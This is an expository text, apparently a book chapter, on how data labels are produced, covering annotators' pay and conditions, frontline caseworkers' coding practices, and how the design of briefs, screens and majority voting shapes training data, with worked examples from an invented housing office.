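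The documents also often contained threats. One client warned that workers who gave poor answers "will be banned and not paid". One platform put new workers through a week of unpaid training called the "boot camp", where instructors told them to think like a machine. Two platforms provided instructions only in English, which most interviewees did not read well, so they relied on Google Translate or on Spanish guides that other workers had written. None of the three platforms let workers change the labels or suggest new ones, though one let them comment on the output of the systems they were checking.

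Strict instructions are useful when annotators need to apply the same rule every time, as in labelling data for self-driving vehicles. A trainee at the boot camp learned that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving vehicle might copy her mistake and crash. But when a client gives equally strict instructions for labelling insults or people's race, annotators give consistent answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree, and the finished dataset contains no record of that disagreement.

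### Pay and the freedom to object

Most annotators can't afford to lose the work. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their account, about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before reaching it lost their earnings. One interviewee with diabetes paid for her insulin with money from a platform. Another, Juan, was locked out despite a high accuracy score and never learned why. He believed that asking could itself lead to a ban.

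More recent evidence comes from *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), a report that the research group DiPLab released in January 2026. It draws on a 2024 survey of workers on two platforms, which received 639 complete responses, and on small focus groups, most of them held in 2025. Respondents' hourly pay was $1.22, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01. But they worked only about 12 hours a week on platforms, so they earned an average of $58.76 a month from them, compared with a national minimum wage of about $147.

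Unreliable income seems to be at least as serious a problem. Three in four respondents depended on platforms to pay their bills, yet when the researchers grouped them by how much their earnings had varied over three months, the group with the most variation was the largest. One worker waited 39 days for a platform to release his money, then until the start of the next month for it to reach his card. Another recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. Because the researchers recruited respondents through paid tasks on the two platforms, the survey can't show how outsourcing firms treat their staff. In FES's *Dual roles in the data workers inquiry project*, a researcher who is also a data worker describes reports that staff at Kenyan firms had to work unpaid hours or risk dismissal.

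Clients may also misjudge whom they are hiring. Six in ten of the Egyptian respondents had a science or technical degree, and one engineer wondered whether to hide his qualification to get more work. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of clients, found that they often have naive ideas about who the workers are and what they can do. Clients then use improvised tests that ignore workers' expertise to select them, which harms the quality of the data.

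Payment by the item discourages careful thought because the items that need the most attention pay the least for the time spent. At a hypothetical rate of 3 cents a label, an annotator who spends 30 seconds on each item earns $3.60 an hour, but one who spends three minutes on a difficult item is working at a rate of 60 cents an hour. Some of the practitioners Miceli and Posada interviewed linked cheap labour to poor data. That is plausible, but the study did not compare labels from better-paid and worse-paid workers.

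### What annotators contribute from their own experience

Annotators have to interpret even a strict brief. Positionality is the way people's social position and experience shape what they see in the data. Suppose a client asks for photographs of people in "professional clothing" without defining the term. An annotator will think of what office workers wear where she lives, and the client may never realise that it left the decision to her.

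Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) found that social biases can enter the data unintentionally when clients' instructions do not address positionality. They also argue that the gap between what workers see and what clients expect depends on many people besides the individual worker. They therefore want clients to treat annotators' viewpoints as a normal part of classification, not as faults to remove.

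Annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia mostly suppressed their own judgement, but a single project can require them both to suppress it and to use it. In the face project, the client fixed the labels for sex, age and ethnicity, but also asked the annotator to choose five keywords for each image. The annotator who wrote the keywords called most of them "pretty obvious". Keywords that are obvious to a refugee in Sofia may not be obvious to a phone user in Seoul, and a developer who later used them could not tell whose common sense they reflected.

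*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares annotation with psychology, which long drew conclusions about all humanity from experiments on people in rich Western countries. In annotation, clients in those countries ask people elsewhere to apply Western social categories, often to data about Western societies. Smart and colleagues ask whether labels made this way mean the same thing in another place. Dataset makers have shown limited interest in that question. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) found that people who create image datasets valued impartiality over positionality and efficiency over care.

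### The dispute over bias and power

Many researchers trace bad labels to the annotators. For example, Christoph Hube and colleagues argued in 2019 that crowdworkers with extreme personal opinions can distort labels, especially when the task is to detect opinions or sentiment. They considered reducing this effect crucial for better data and proposed ways to do it.

*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) argues that much of the research on annotators' bias looks for the cause in the wrong place. It says this research relies on three doubtful assumptions: that every item has one true label, that annotators have enough freedom to depart from it, and that their own judgement makes the data worse. The paper argues that clients decide what is true before the work begins, and that annotators who disagree risk their income.

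Miceli and colleagues open with the example of Facebook, whose software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as not "real" and closed their accounts. A larger and more varied list of names might have prevented this, but it would not have settled who may decide what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed a real-name rule at all. They accept that work on bias can reduce harm, but object that it often doesn't address questions like these.

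The two explanations fit different kinds of error. Bias among annotators can explain why people with the same brief give different answers. In the invented housing office, one annotator might think tenants in debt have only themselves to blame and mark fewer of them as "high need". Power is a better explanation for errors that all annotators make. Many notes from the south estate are short because the officer and the tenant could not understand each other. If the brief offers only "high need" and "not high need", and requires the second for any note without evidence of need, every careful annotator will label those tenants wrongly. Because the annotators all agree, the office will have no warning of the error.

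The remedies differ too. Someone worried about biased annotators would screen or train them, ask more people to label each item, or correct for their disagreements statistically. These steps would not correct a mistake in the brief. Miceli and colleagues would treat annotators as allies who can spot problems, improve their working conditions, investigate the clients, and record who made each decision. But annotators who are well paid and understand the purpose of the work may still be biased against people in debt.

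An experiment could help settle how much each cause matters. Researchers could write two briefs for the same task, assign them at random to annotators from different backgrounds, and measure whether the labels vary more with the brief or with the annotator. Neither field study did this, counted how many labels were wrong, or followed the data into a finished product.

Small interview studies can't show how common a practice is. The fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia covered two companies that were willing to admit researchers, who had to sign confidentiality agreements. The Venezuelan interviewees came from online workers' groups and their contacts, so isolated workers were probably missing. Nati, Elisabeth, Eva and several others appear in both studies under the same code names, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence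 in Latin America* (2025) builds on both with a larger dataset from Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela.

The studies are stronger as evidence of how a label can go wrong than of how often this happens. One client, for example, used "other" to mean that there was no face in the box. Cases like this give a team that commissions labels good reason to check the brief before it checks the annotators, because the team controls the brief and one mistake in it can affect every item.

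### What to put in an annotation brief

The designer in the invented housing office asks to see the data team's brief for labelling the 6,000 visit notes. It has two labels, each with a one-sentence explanation. Because the notes describe tenants' debts and illnesses, the office first has to establish whether it is allowed to show them to an outside firm and, if so, remove names and addresses. The designer then drafts a new version of the brief.

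| Part of the brief | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We will use your labels to develop software that suggests which tenants should get a weekly visit from a caseworker. We will not use them for evictions or fraud checks. |
| Context | Housing officers wrote these notes after home visits. On the south estate they had no interpreter, so a short note may mean that the officer and the tenant could not understand each other. |
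| Labels | High need / Not high need / Unclear. If you choose "unclear", tell us why: too little information, contradictory information, a language problem, or another reason. |
| Objections | If you think a label or an instruction is wrong, write to the named contact at the housing office, who will reply within two working days. This will not affect your score, your pay or your access to work. |
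| Time and pay | We expect a note to take about four minutes, and some will take longer. We pay by the hour, including for training, questions and objections. |

The statement of purpose helps annotators make difficult decisions. Staff at the Argentine firm told Miceli and Posada that they would work better if they knew more about the client's product. Some clients keep this secret for commercial reasons, but few would lose anything by revealing as much as the draft does. The managers must also be willing to keep the promise about evictions and fraud checks.

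An "unclear" option costs money because the office pays for labels it can't use in training. Annotators paid by the item may also choose it too often so they can move on, which is another reason to pay by the hour. The data team should read a sample of the notes marked "unclear", and should never count those notes as "not high need" to fill the gaps.

The address for objections has to reach someone at the housing office. At the Argentine firm, workers' concerns passed through several managers and rarely reached the client. Direct contact can also save the client money. Miceli and Posada saw clients withdraw tasks, rewrite the instructions and start again, which an early question from an annotator might have prevented.

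The designer can use the time estimate to check the price. At four minutes each, 6,000 notes take 400 hours, or 800 if two people read every note. If a firm's quote covers only 200 hours, its annotators will have two minutes for each note, however careful the brief is. The contract should also state the annotators' hourly wage, because the firm may not pass a generous fee on to them.

Before paying to have every note labeled, the office can have a few annotators label 100 notes from each estate. If they mark 10 of the northern notes and 45 of the southern ones as unclear, a large part of the southern record can't support either label. The office would do better to spend the remaining money on interpreters and new visits.

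## How frontline staff label the people they serve

The 6,000 visit notes in the invented housing office began as conversations. Suppose a tenant on the south estate tells an officer about the damp in her son's bedroom, his asthma, and her fear of losing the flat because she is behind with the rent. The officer types "damp in bedroom, son asthmatic, arrears" and picks two codes from a menu, "repair request" and "rent arrears". At the end of the month, the office reports the total for each code to the city council. Two years later, the data team turns the visit into a row of training data. Because the officer never ticked "high need", the row becomes an example of a tenant who doesn't need intensive support.

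The officer left the tenant's fear of eviction out of his note, and he lost the boy's asthma when he chose the codes. The office then had an answer to a question he may never have considered. Frontline staff have an advantage over annotators at an outsourcing firm because they have met the person and can ask them more questions. But they label people between other tasks, and often for somebody else's report.

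### A homelessness programme with 113 labels

*Aligning Data with the Goals of an Organization and Its Workers* (Gondimalla, Sreekanth and colleagues, 2024) studies a government-run programme for homeless people in a mid-sized American city. About 30 clinically trained caseworkers look after long-term clients and help people who walk in for a bus ticket, their mail or an identity document. A caseworker may see 50 to 60 clients in a day. Walk-in meetings can last up to about 30 minutes, but 50 clients in an eight-hour day leave less than ten minutes for each, including paperwork.

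After a meeting or phone call, the caseworker writes a free-text note and then chooses from a list of 113 labels. Of these, 28 describe the type of contact and 85 describe an "intervention", such as a referral, a bus pass or a successful housing application. The IT department adds up the labels every month. Staff upload the totals to a local database of homelessness services and use them in reports to funders and the city.

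The researchers analysed six years of these records, which contained 63,485 notes about 1,691 clients and 108,704 labels. Nearly 93 per cent of the labels recorded only the type of contact, and three of the four most common ones meant much the same thing. The other 7,920 recorded an intervention, so at most one note in eight had such a label. About three-quarters of those labels concerned income, which leaves some 1,900 for housing, medical care and everything else, or little more than one per client in six years.

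Caseworkers said they left some of their work unlabelled because they had no time to search the list, or because they had forgotten half of what they had done by the end of a busy meeting. Labelling fell sharply after a new system replaced a single page of labels with drop-down menus that took several clicks. One manager said that logging a short conversation could take longer than having it. As a result, anyone who saw only the totals might think that the programme hardly ever helped people find housing.

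Staff also disagreed about what the labels meant. They might choose "birth certificate" when they ordered one, when the application failed or when the document arrived, so a single order could appear several times in records that left out most of their work. These duplicates distorted the programme's estimates of how much money it needed for application fees.

### Work that funders don't count

Many of the labels existed because a funder wanted a count. The programme paid the fees for birth certificates and state identity cards and counted them, but it had no label for social security cards, which cost it nothing. One caseworker described waiting for about a thousand of those cards to arrive.

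The labels also hid how much effort a case had taken. A caseworker who spoke to three agencies about a client might record one "collateral contact", the label for dealing with another organisation. Another caseworker compared a case that took two years and 40 housing applications with one that took three months and two applications, but the totals would show only whether each person had a home.

The clients who need most of this uncounted work often have a criminal record, which leads most landlords to reject them, or a severe addiction that they must treat before they can apply. The missing labels probably affect these clients more than others, which would be a form of label bias, though Gondimalla and colleagues did not compare groups. If the city judged caseworkers by their totals, those who took on the hardest cases would look the least productive.

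More detailed labels would help, but they can mislead too. One of the programme's analysts pointed out that an application may fail just because someone left out a document, so a long list of refusals doesn't prove that a case is difficult. Even a plain label such as "no show" can be interpreted in different ways. A caseworker might respond to several missed appointments with extra reminders, while Gondimalla and colleagues suggest that "no shows" linked to housing rejections could indicate a lack of compliance. The second interpretation blames the client, who may have missed the appointments because they couldn't afford the bus fare.

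### What staff thought of 15 ideas

Gondimalla and colleagues interviewed five caseworkers and a manager, then drew up 15 ideas for improving the labels. They discussed the ideas, each presented as a four-panel storyboard, with four of the caseworkers, two managers and two programme analysts, who study the programme's data systems. Managers and analysts skipped ideas that had little to do with their work. The table covers most of the ideas.

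| Idea | Caseworkers | Managers and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Use labels to search a client's notes, or to show trends on a dashboard | Strongly in favour | In favour, if the same data also gave totals for budgets |
| Show how labels affect funding | Wanted to know, but had mixed views on a dashboard and liked the idea of training | Analysts thought a dashboard would work best |
| Make labels more detailed | Strongly in favour | In favour, but wanted to merge some labels and feared that people would misread others |
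| Write notes in a standard format | Wanted flexible guidelines that would not distract them from the client | Wanted easier access to the details of a case |
| Make it easier to add and remove labels | In favour | In favour, though analysts were unsure that caseworkers would make suggestions |
| Let AI suggest labels from the note | In favour, if they made the final choice | In favour, but worried that staff would rely on it too much |
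| Show labels that staff rarely use | Divided, partly because it might put pressure on individuals | Managers thought it would reveal blind spots |
| Send reminders to label | Neutral, as long as reminders did not interrupt them | Managers suggested reminders or compulsory steps |

Staff have a reason to label accurately when they use the labels themselves. The caseworkers were most enthusiastic about ideas that would help them with their clients. They searched old notes by keyword to find out what a colleague had already tried, but the same document might appear as "BC", "birth certificate" or "identity card". They could also order only a limited number of birth certificates for a client each year, and a reliable label would let them see at a glance how many had been ordered.

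That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers did not test any of the ideas in practice. Their participants were volunteers from one organisation, and none were clients. A client might not want every new caseworker to begin with a chart of past refusals.

### What Danish caseworkers would not write down

Caseworkers in the American programme wanted the records to show more of what they knew, but those at a job centre in Denmark's capital region deliberately kept some of their knowledge out. For *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers there during four weeks of visits between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. The caseworkers knew that the municipality hoped to use AI to predict long-term unemployment.

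The law required caseworkers to place most people on cash benefits in one of two groups. Group 2.2, "ready to work", was for those who could take a full-time job within three months. Group 2.3, "ready for activation measures", was for those who needed something else first, such as treatment or a course. To put someone in 2.3, a caseworker needed evidence such as medical records, which could be slow to arrive or incomplete. One man was still in 2.2 after eight years without work, and his caseworker could only suppose that some document was missing. There was also political pressure to use 2.2, as the government wanted to move 20,700 people there from 2.3.

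The caseworkers therefore made finer distinctions in conversation. A "light" 2.2 was close to getting a job, while a "heavy" one had problems that the official label did not reflect. A "coming 2.3" was waiting for paperwork. They also spoke of "the lazy", "the difficult" and "the psychopaths". The caseworkers used these descriptions to decide who should take on a case and what to offer the client.

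The caseworkers refused to type the same words into the case file, for several reasons. Clients had a right to read their files, and nobody wants to read that officials call them "heavy". An outsider might mistake a passing remark for a diagnosis. People also change, and the caseworkers feared that a written label would stay with someone for too long. One of them had taken over a client whom a colleague described as aggressive, and saw no sign of aggression. They also worried that the arrival of AI would lead software to spread such labels further.

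Petersen and colleagues treat these as moral reasons, and the caseworkers' concern for their clients seems sincere. But keeping a label out of the file also prevents the client from learning why the job centre treats him as it does. It doesn't stop the label from lasting either, because caseworkers often picked up a description from whoever had the case before. They passed on the word "aggressive" this way without writing it down.

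### What a model would learn from the job centre's records

Computer scientists on the same research project were trying to predict long-term unemployment from the centre's anonymised records. They needed to know which cases had ended with a job, but the most common recorded reasons for leaving a group were "other" and "change to other match group". The files also contained little about why a caseworker had put someone in a group. If a model were trained on these records, the man with eight years out of work could be used as an example of someone who is ready for a job, even though his caseworker believed he wasn't.

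Software might infer some of what the caseworkers left unsaid. For instance, years without work are on file and may be a sign of a "heavy" case, but Petersen and colleagues note that they don't know whether caseworkers regard all long-term unemployed people as heavy. Other signs, such as a smell of alcohol at a meeting, are in the data only if someone records them.

Adding the missing adjectives would make the records more complete, but it would also put words like "lazy" into the training data. Petersen and colleagues suggest that AI would be better used to retrieve and organise case records. They cite earlier research in which job centre staff wanted predictions of waiting times, such as how long medical records would take to arrive. Such predictions could have dealt with one cause of the wrong labels at this job centre.

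Expert judgement can be a poor ground truth even when professionals write down their conclusions. *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a large American hospital whose managers evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them in practice.

### Three ways to design labels with experts

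Experts also label data specifically to train models. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three patterns in how teams do this. In principled design, the team writes detailed rules before anyone labels anything. In iterative design, the team starts labelling and revises the rules as difficult cases turn up. In improvisational design, the team works out the categories as it goes along. The study was based on interviews with 15 data scientists, according to *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025).

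At the Danish job centre, the law fixed two groups in advance and caseworkers improvised the rest in conversation, so what the caseworkers learned never improved the official scheme. An iterative process could have separated the useful distinctions from the insults. "Coming 2.3", for example, describes the state of someone's paperwork, and the centre could have recorded it as "waiting for medical evidence" without embarrassing anyone. A data team could also have used that label to identify which 2.2 classifications to treat with caution.

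*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes iterative design under good conditions. Experts labelled 4,032 tutor remarks from 110 sessions and discussed their disagreements. When they could not settle a case, they set it aside until they had developed clearer rules. A caseworker with 50 clients a day can't work like that, but a team could discuss five puzzling cases at a monthly meeting.

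Totals from before and after a revision to the labels may not mean the same thing. The managers in the American programme wanted to keep the definitions of old labels, and the reasons for removing them, so that they could still compare figures over time.

### Staff discretion

A caseworker at the Danish job centre was responsible for a woman whom Petersen and colleagues call Lene. Lene was in group 2.2, so she had to apply for two jobs a week, but she found it hard even to get up in the morning. The caseworker asked her for two applications in two weeks instead. By law, the caseworker should have reported Lene to the team that stops people's benefits, but thought that this would achieve nothing and that she would break down.

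If Lene was in the wrong group, her caseworker spared her the consequences of a bad label. But the arrangement depended on who handled her case. Someone with the same problems and a stricter caseworker could have lost their benefits, with no way of knowing that others got more time.

Discretion also affected who received help. One caseworker ran a course on job skills and invited only "the best 2.3s", because they were the most likely to move into 2.2. This may have been a sensible use of the places, but it could also have favoured people the caseworker found easy to talk to. Nobody could check, because the records did not show which clients the caseworker considered "best".

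Petersen and colleagues studied the caseworkers' reasoning without judging whether it was right, and they left the clients' view to later research. Their study therefore can't show whether discretion helped some groups more than others. In the health-spending study, doctors could correct a biased score but barely did so, which is a reason not to count on staff to fix a bad scheme.

A service can keep some of the benefits of discretion by asking staff to record exceptions. Each entry should state the rule, the circumstances and an end date, as in "one application a week until 1 June, because she is waiting for treatment", and should not describe the person's character. A manager could then check whether some groups get far more exceptions than others. That comparison matters more than any single entry, because a plausible reason can still hide prejudice. Staff will record exceptions only if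 the rules allow them, since Lene's caseworker would have been documenting a breach of the law. Without such a record, a model trained on staff decisions, like the one Amsterdam built, can't distinguish justified exceptions from prejudiced ones.

### Choices behind a labelling screen

A designer has to find out who may change the labels on a screen before drawing it. In the American programme, some caseworkers had asked managers for a social security card label, but managers never heard about other gaps. The interviews in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) describe a more cooperative arrangement, in which designers and subject experts write the rules for labels together and check them. Funders may insist on certain codes, but a service can usually add its own. A reasonable approach is to let anyone who uses the labels propose a change and have a named manager answer within a month.

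Keeping the note attached to the code lets a later reader check what the code meant. Some tools also collect the reason for each label. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021) presents Ziva, which gives experts five ways to justify a label they have given to a piece of text. Reasons take time to write, though. A case note may also contain details of an illness or a violent partner, and most people who need the totals don't need to read the notes.

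The Danish study shows that whether clients see their label affects what staff are willing to record. Staff can be careless or unkind when the client will never see the label, but when the client will see it, they may leave their frank opinion off the record and share it with colleagues in person. The best protection against both is a label that describes what the service will do, because an officer can comfortably tell a tenant, "I have recommended weekly visits." Clients who can see their label still need a separate procedure for correcting it.

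Staffing plans should include time for labelling. An officer who makes six visits a day and spends five minutes on labelling for each visit needs two and a half hours a week for it. If managers don't provide that time, officers will spend less time with tenants or choose whatever code comes first.

### The housing office's visit screen

In the invented housing office, officers fill in a screen after each visit. It has a box for the note on one page and 60 codes in five menus on another. Below the menus is a tick box for "high need". Officers can't close the screen without choosing a code, so many pick "general contact", which is at the top of the first menu. The service designer asks three officers to show her how they use it and then writes a replacement:

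> What did the tenant ask for or worry about? (Use their own words where you can.)
>
> What did you do? Ordered a repair / Gave debt advice / Arranged a medical appointment / Contacted other services (how many?) / Something else (please write)
>
> Would weekly visits from a caseworker help this tenant? Yes / No / Can't tell yet. Please give your reason.
>
> If you can't tell yet, what is missing? An interpreter / A document / More time with the tenant / Something else (please write)
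>
> Did you make an exception to a rule? No / Yes (which rule, why, and until when?)

The first question lets officers record the tenant's fear of eviction. The second replaces the 60 codes with a short list, which the software converts into the totals the council needs. Officers can count four phone calls as four. The designer reads the "something else" answers every month to see which options are missing.

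The third question replaces the "high need" box and is about the decision the office has to make. Before leaving, the officer tells the tenant what he will recommend and why, through an interpreter if needed. If he skips the question, the system stores "not answered" and never converts it to "no".

The data team objects that "can't tell yet" leaves it fewer rows for training. It does, but the lost rows were never reliable examples of tenants who could manage alone. The officers' objection is more practical: they have to write more than before. The designer times the screen on 20 real visits and agrees to cut a question if filling it in takes longer than five minutes.

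She wants to keep the fourth question whatever happens. She has no budget for interpreters, and until now the managers have had no figures on how often officers needed one. The new screen will give them a monthly count of visits where an officer could not judge the tenant's need because nobody could translate.

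## Choosing labellers and handling their disagreement

In the invented housing office, one officer judges each visit, so nobody learns whether a colleague would have judged it differently. Organisations that can afford it have several people label the same item. When these labellers disagree, as they often do, the organisation usually takes a majority vote, recording the most common answer as the label and dropping the others from the dataset.

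Suppose the office also collects tenants' reports of remarks by neighbours. It wants to label each remark "abusive" or "not abusive" and phone the tenant the same day if the label is "abusive". A tenant from a migrant family reports that a neighbour told her, "You people always get the new kitchens." Some labellers will read this as a grumble about repairs, others as a remark about where her family comes from.

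### How a majority vote can bury a minority's judgement

Imagine that 80 per cent of the labellers the office can hire belong to a group that such remarks don't target, and that they find a remark like this abusive 30 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent belong to the targeted group and find it abusive 90 per cent of the time. A labeller picked at random then answers "abusive" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If five people label each remark, a majority means at least three of them:

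P(at least 3 of 5) = 10 × 0.42³ × 0.58² + 5 × 0.42⁴ × 0.58 + 0.42⁵ ≈ 0.35

The office would phone only about 35 of every 100 tenants who report such remarks, although nine in ten people in the targeted group find them abusive. For about a third of the remarks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), none of the five labellers would belong to that group.

Hiring more labellers from the same pool would make this worse.

| Labellers per remark | Chance of an "abusive" majority |
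|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 11 | 29% |
| 25 | 21% |
| 101 | 5% |

Because 58 per cent of the pool's answers are "not abusive", a larger sample is more likely to produce a "not abusive" majority. Changing who the labellers are has a much bigger effect. Five labellers from outside the targeted group would reach an "abusive" majority 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for three from the targeted group and two from outside it, and 99 per cent for five from the targeted group.

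These figures don't show whether the remark is abusive, so the office has to choose whose judgement suits the decision it is making. If it wants to find tenants who may need support, it seems right to give most weight to people who know what it is like to receive such remarks. If it were deciding whether to evict the neighbour, a vote among labellers would not be enough, and the office would need a hearing and a rule he could have known about.

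Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that majority voting routinely silences minorities. They selected 346 papers that dealt with annotation in some depth from 30,897 presented at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and grouped the findings into themes. They cite evidence that annotators are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. They conclude that the majority's answer usually reflects a Western, white and male perspective.

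The review leaves out journals, concentrates on conferences held in English, and does not estimate how often majority labels are wrong. It is better evidence that researchers repeatedly encounter the problem than of its size.

### What agreement scores measure

Organisations often judge the quality of labels by how far the labellers agree. A simple percentage can mislead when one label is rare. Two people who each call one remark in ten abusive would agree on 82 per cent of remarks even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

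κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people label 100 remarks. Both choose "abusive" for 5 remarks and "not abusive" for 85. They disagree about the other 10, of which each calls a different five abusive. Then pₒ = 0.90. Each used "abusive" 10 times, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is fairly modest, even though the labellers agreed on 90 per cent of the remarks. Related scores, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two labellers.

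Labellers can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because kappa measures only how consistent they are with one another. Two people who assume that a remark without a slur can't be abusive would score close to 1 and both miss the remark about the kitchens. The same happens when a client's instructions contain the mistake.

Munir and colleagues add that these scores reward an organisation for removing people who disagree. If four of the office's five labellers share a view and the fifth does not, the office can raise its score by dismissing the fifth. A manager with a target for kappa therefore has a reason to dismiss her, even if she was the only one who understood the remark.

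Agreement between labellers is more informative when the question is factual. If two people disagree about whether a visit note mentions an interpreter, the instructions are probably unclear or somebody is being careless.

### Five alternatives, from cheap to expensive

In 2013 the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed "crowd truth", the idea that disagreement between crowd workers is useful information about the item they are labelling. They later listed the belief in a single true answer among seven myths of annotation. Researchers who build on crowd truth often call their approach perspectivist.

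The cheapest alternative to a majority vote is to keep every individual label. The office would pay for little more than storage, and it could change its rule later. If it phoned whenever at least two of the five labellers chose "abusive", it would reach about 70 per cent of the tenants who reported such remarks instead of 35 per cent. It would also make more unnecessary calls. For a remark that only one labeller in ten finds abusive, the chance of a call would rise from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The lower threshold seems worth it here because an unnecessary call does little harm.

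For a little more money, an organisation can ask labellers about themselves and report the results by group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) combines human and model labels to estimate each group's average rating. In its two datasets, on politeness and offensiveness, ratings differed significantly between groups, most of all by age. But five random labellers would on average include only one member of the targeted group, so the office could compare groups only across many remarks. Analysts also tend to drop small groups. Munir and colleagues cite research that found this in 42 per cent of experiments.

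The third option is to recruit people with relevant experience. In one study that Munir and colleagues cite, people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowd workers. Finding such people takes time, and the office would be asking them to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. They may also be unable to use the software, because most annotation tools need a desktop computer and about 60 per cent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone.

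A data team can also model each labeller. In 2022 Aida Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained a model to predict every annotator's label, not just the majority label. Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein's 2023 paper *When the Majority is Wrong* also took account of the group that a text targets. These methods need many labels from each person, and they give the organisation a detailed profile of its workers' opinions.

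The last option is to let a chosen panel decide. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer specifies the make-up of a jury and software predicts how its members would vote. Changing the jury altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether comments were toxic. A panel of real people costs more because its members need time to talk, but they can explain what a vote leaves out. Munir and colleagues describe research on posts from conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71 per cent, and local experts had to discuss the context to resolve it.

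Whoever selects a panel can strongly influence the result. In the invented example, a panel of five can produce an "abusive" majority from 16 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on who is on it. The office should therefore publish the make-up of its panel and the reasons for it.

### Asking labellers how their background affects a judgement

Knowing that a labeller is a woman or a migrant doesn't show whether this affected a particular answer. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried asking labellers to explain, while making a judgement, how their social position and experience shaped it. The paper calls this reflexive annotating.

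The researchers recruited 30 people from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced their ratings, tagged each with the parts of their identity that mattered, and gave a short reason. The researchers also interviewed five of them.

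Individual participants often drew on different parts of their identities for different texts. One Black woman cited her gender when criticising the job advertisement and her ethnicity when criticising the beauty advertisement, so a fixed demographic label would have captured only part of her reasoning. Some participants also noticed gaps in their own knowledge. One rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude others who spoke the language perfectly well.

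Some people found these explanations hard to give. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Others withdrew and wrote almost nothing. Arzberger and colleagues also warn that details that seem harmless separately can together identify a person, even without a name.

The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. At that pace, labelling each of the housing office's 6,000 visit notes once would take 1,600 hours, four times the designer's estimate for ordinary labelling. The study had no comparison group, and its texts contained deliberate cues about gender, so it can't show that reflection makes labels more accurate. The office could use the method only for the few remarks its labellers disagree about most, let people skip any question about themselves, and store their explanations separately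 from their names.

### Labelling in workshops

Labellers can also help write the label scheme. In *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026), 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries worked on labels for news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The labels marked harmful reporting, such as blaming the victim, and constructive reporting, such as explaining that a killing was part of a wider pattern.

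The project began in December 2024 with an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Participants labelled articles in small groups and criticised the organisers' draft scheme. They added a label for passive sentences that make the killer seem less responsible, which are common in Spanish-language news. They could not agree whether naming the exact place of a crime was harmful, since practice differs between countries. Translation also caused trouble when the English example "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such murders.

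The organisers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, had enough in common to reach what Gao and colleagues call a tactical consensus, a practical agreement for one purpose and one setting. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found it harder to agree. Afterwards, 28 people continued labelling on their own, with a group chat and weekly meetings for support.

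Those 28 people labelled about 15 articles each, so the project produced roughly 430 sets of labels in ten months. The first workshop was unpaid. Participants received $60 for the second round of workshops, or $100 if they led a group, and between $40 and $190 for later labelling. Some payments arrived late because the universities had no good way to send money to so many countries, and the researchers sometimes had to advance the funds. Reading about murdered women was distressing, although participants said working together helped.

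The paper also thanks the contributors by name. Annotators rarely get such credit, but naming them publicly links them to work on violence against women. Tenants who label their neighbours' remarks would face a more immediate risk, so the housing office should keep their names private unless they ask for credit.

Gao and colleagues did not compare their results with those of ordinary labelling, and they acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. A workshop of tenants and landlords might never reach a tactical consensus. The first workshop is probably the most practical part for a service to copy, since a few hours of discussion exposed faults in the scheme before anybody had labelled thousands of items with it.

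### Differences within groups, and plain mistakes

Critics of this attention to groups object that members of a group don't think alike, and the evidence largely supports them. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used 43,402 ratings by 971 people to study language models. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated comments only about a fifth of a point higher than the average annotator, and women and men hardly differed. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment the same average rating, but the men all chose middling answers, while two of the women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

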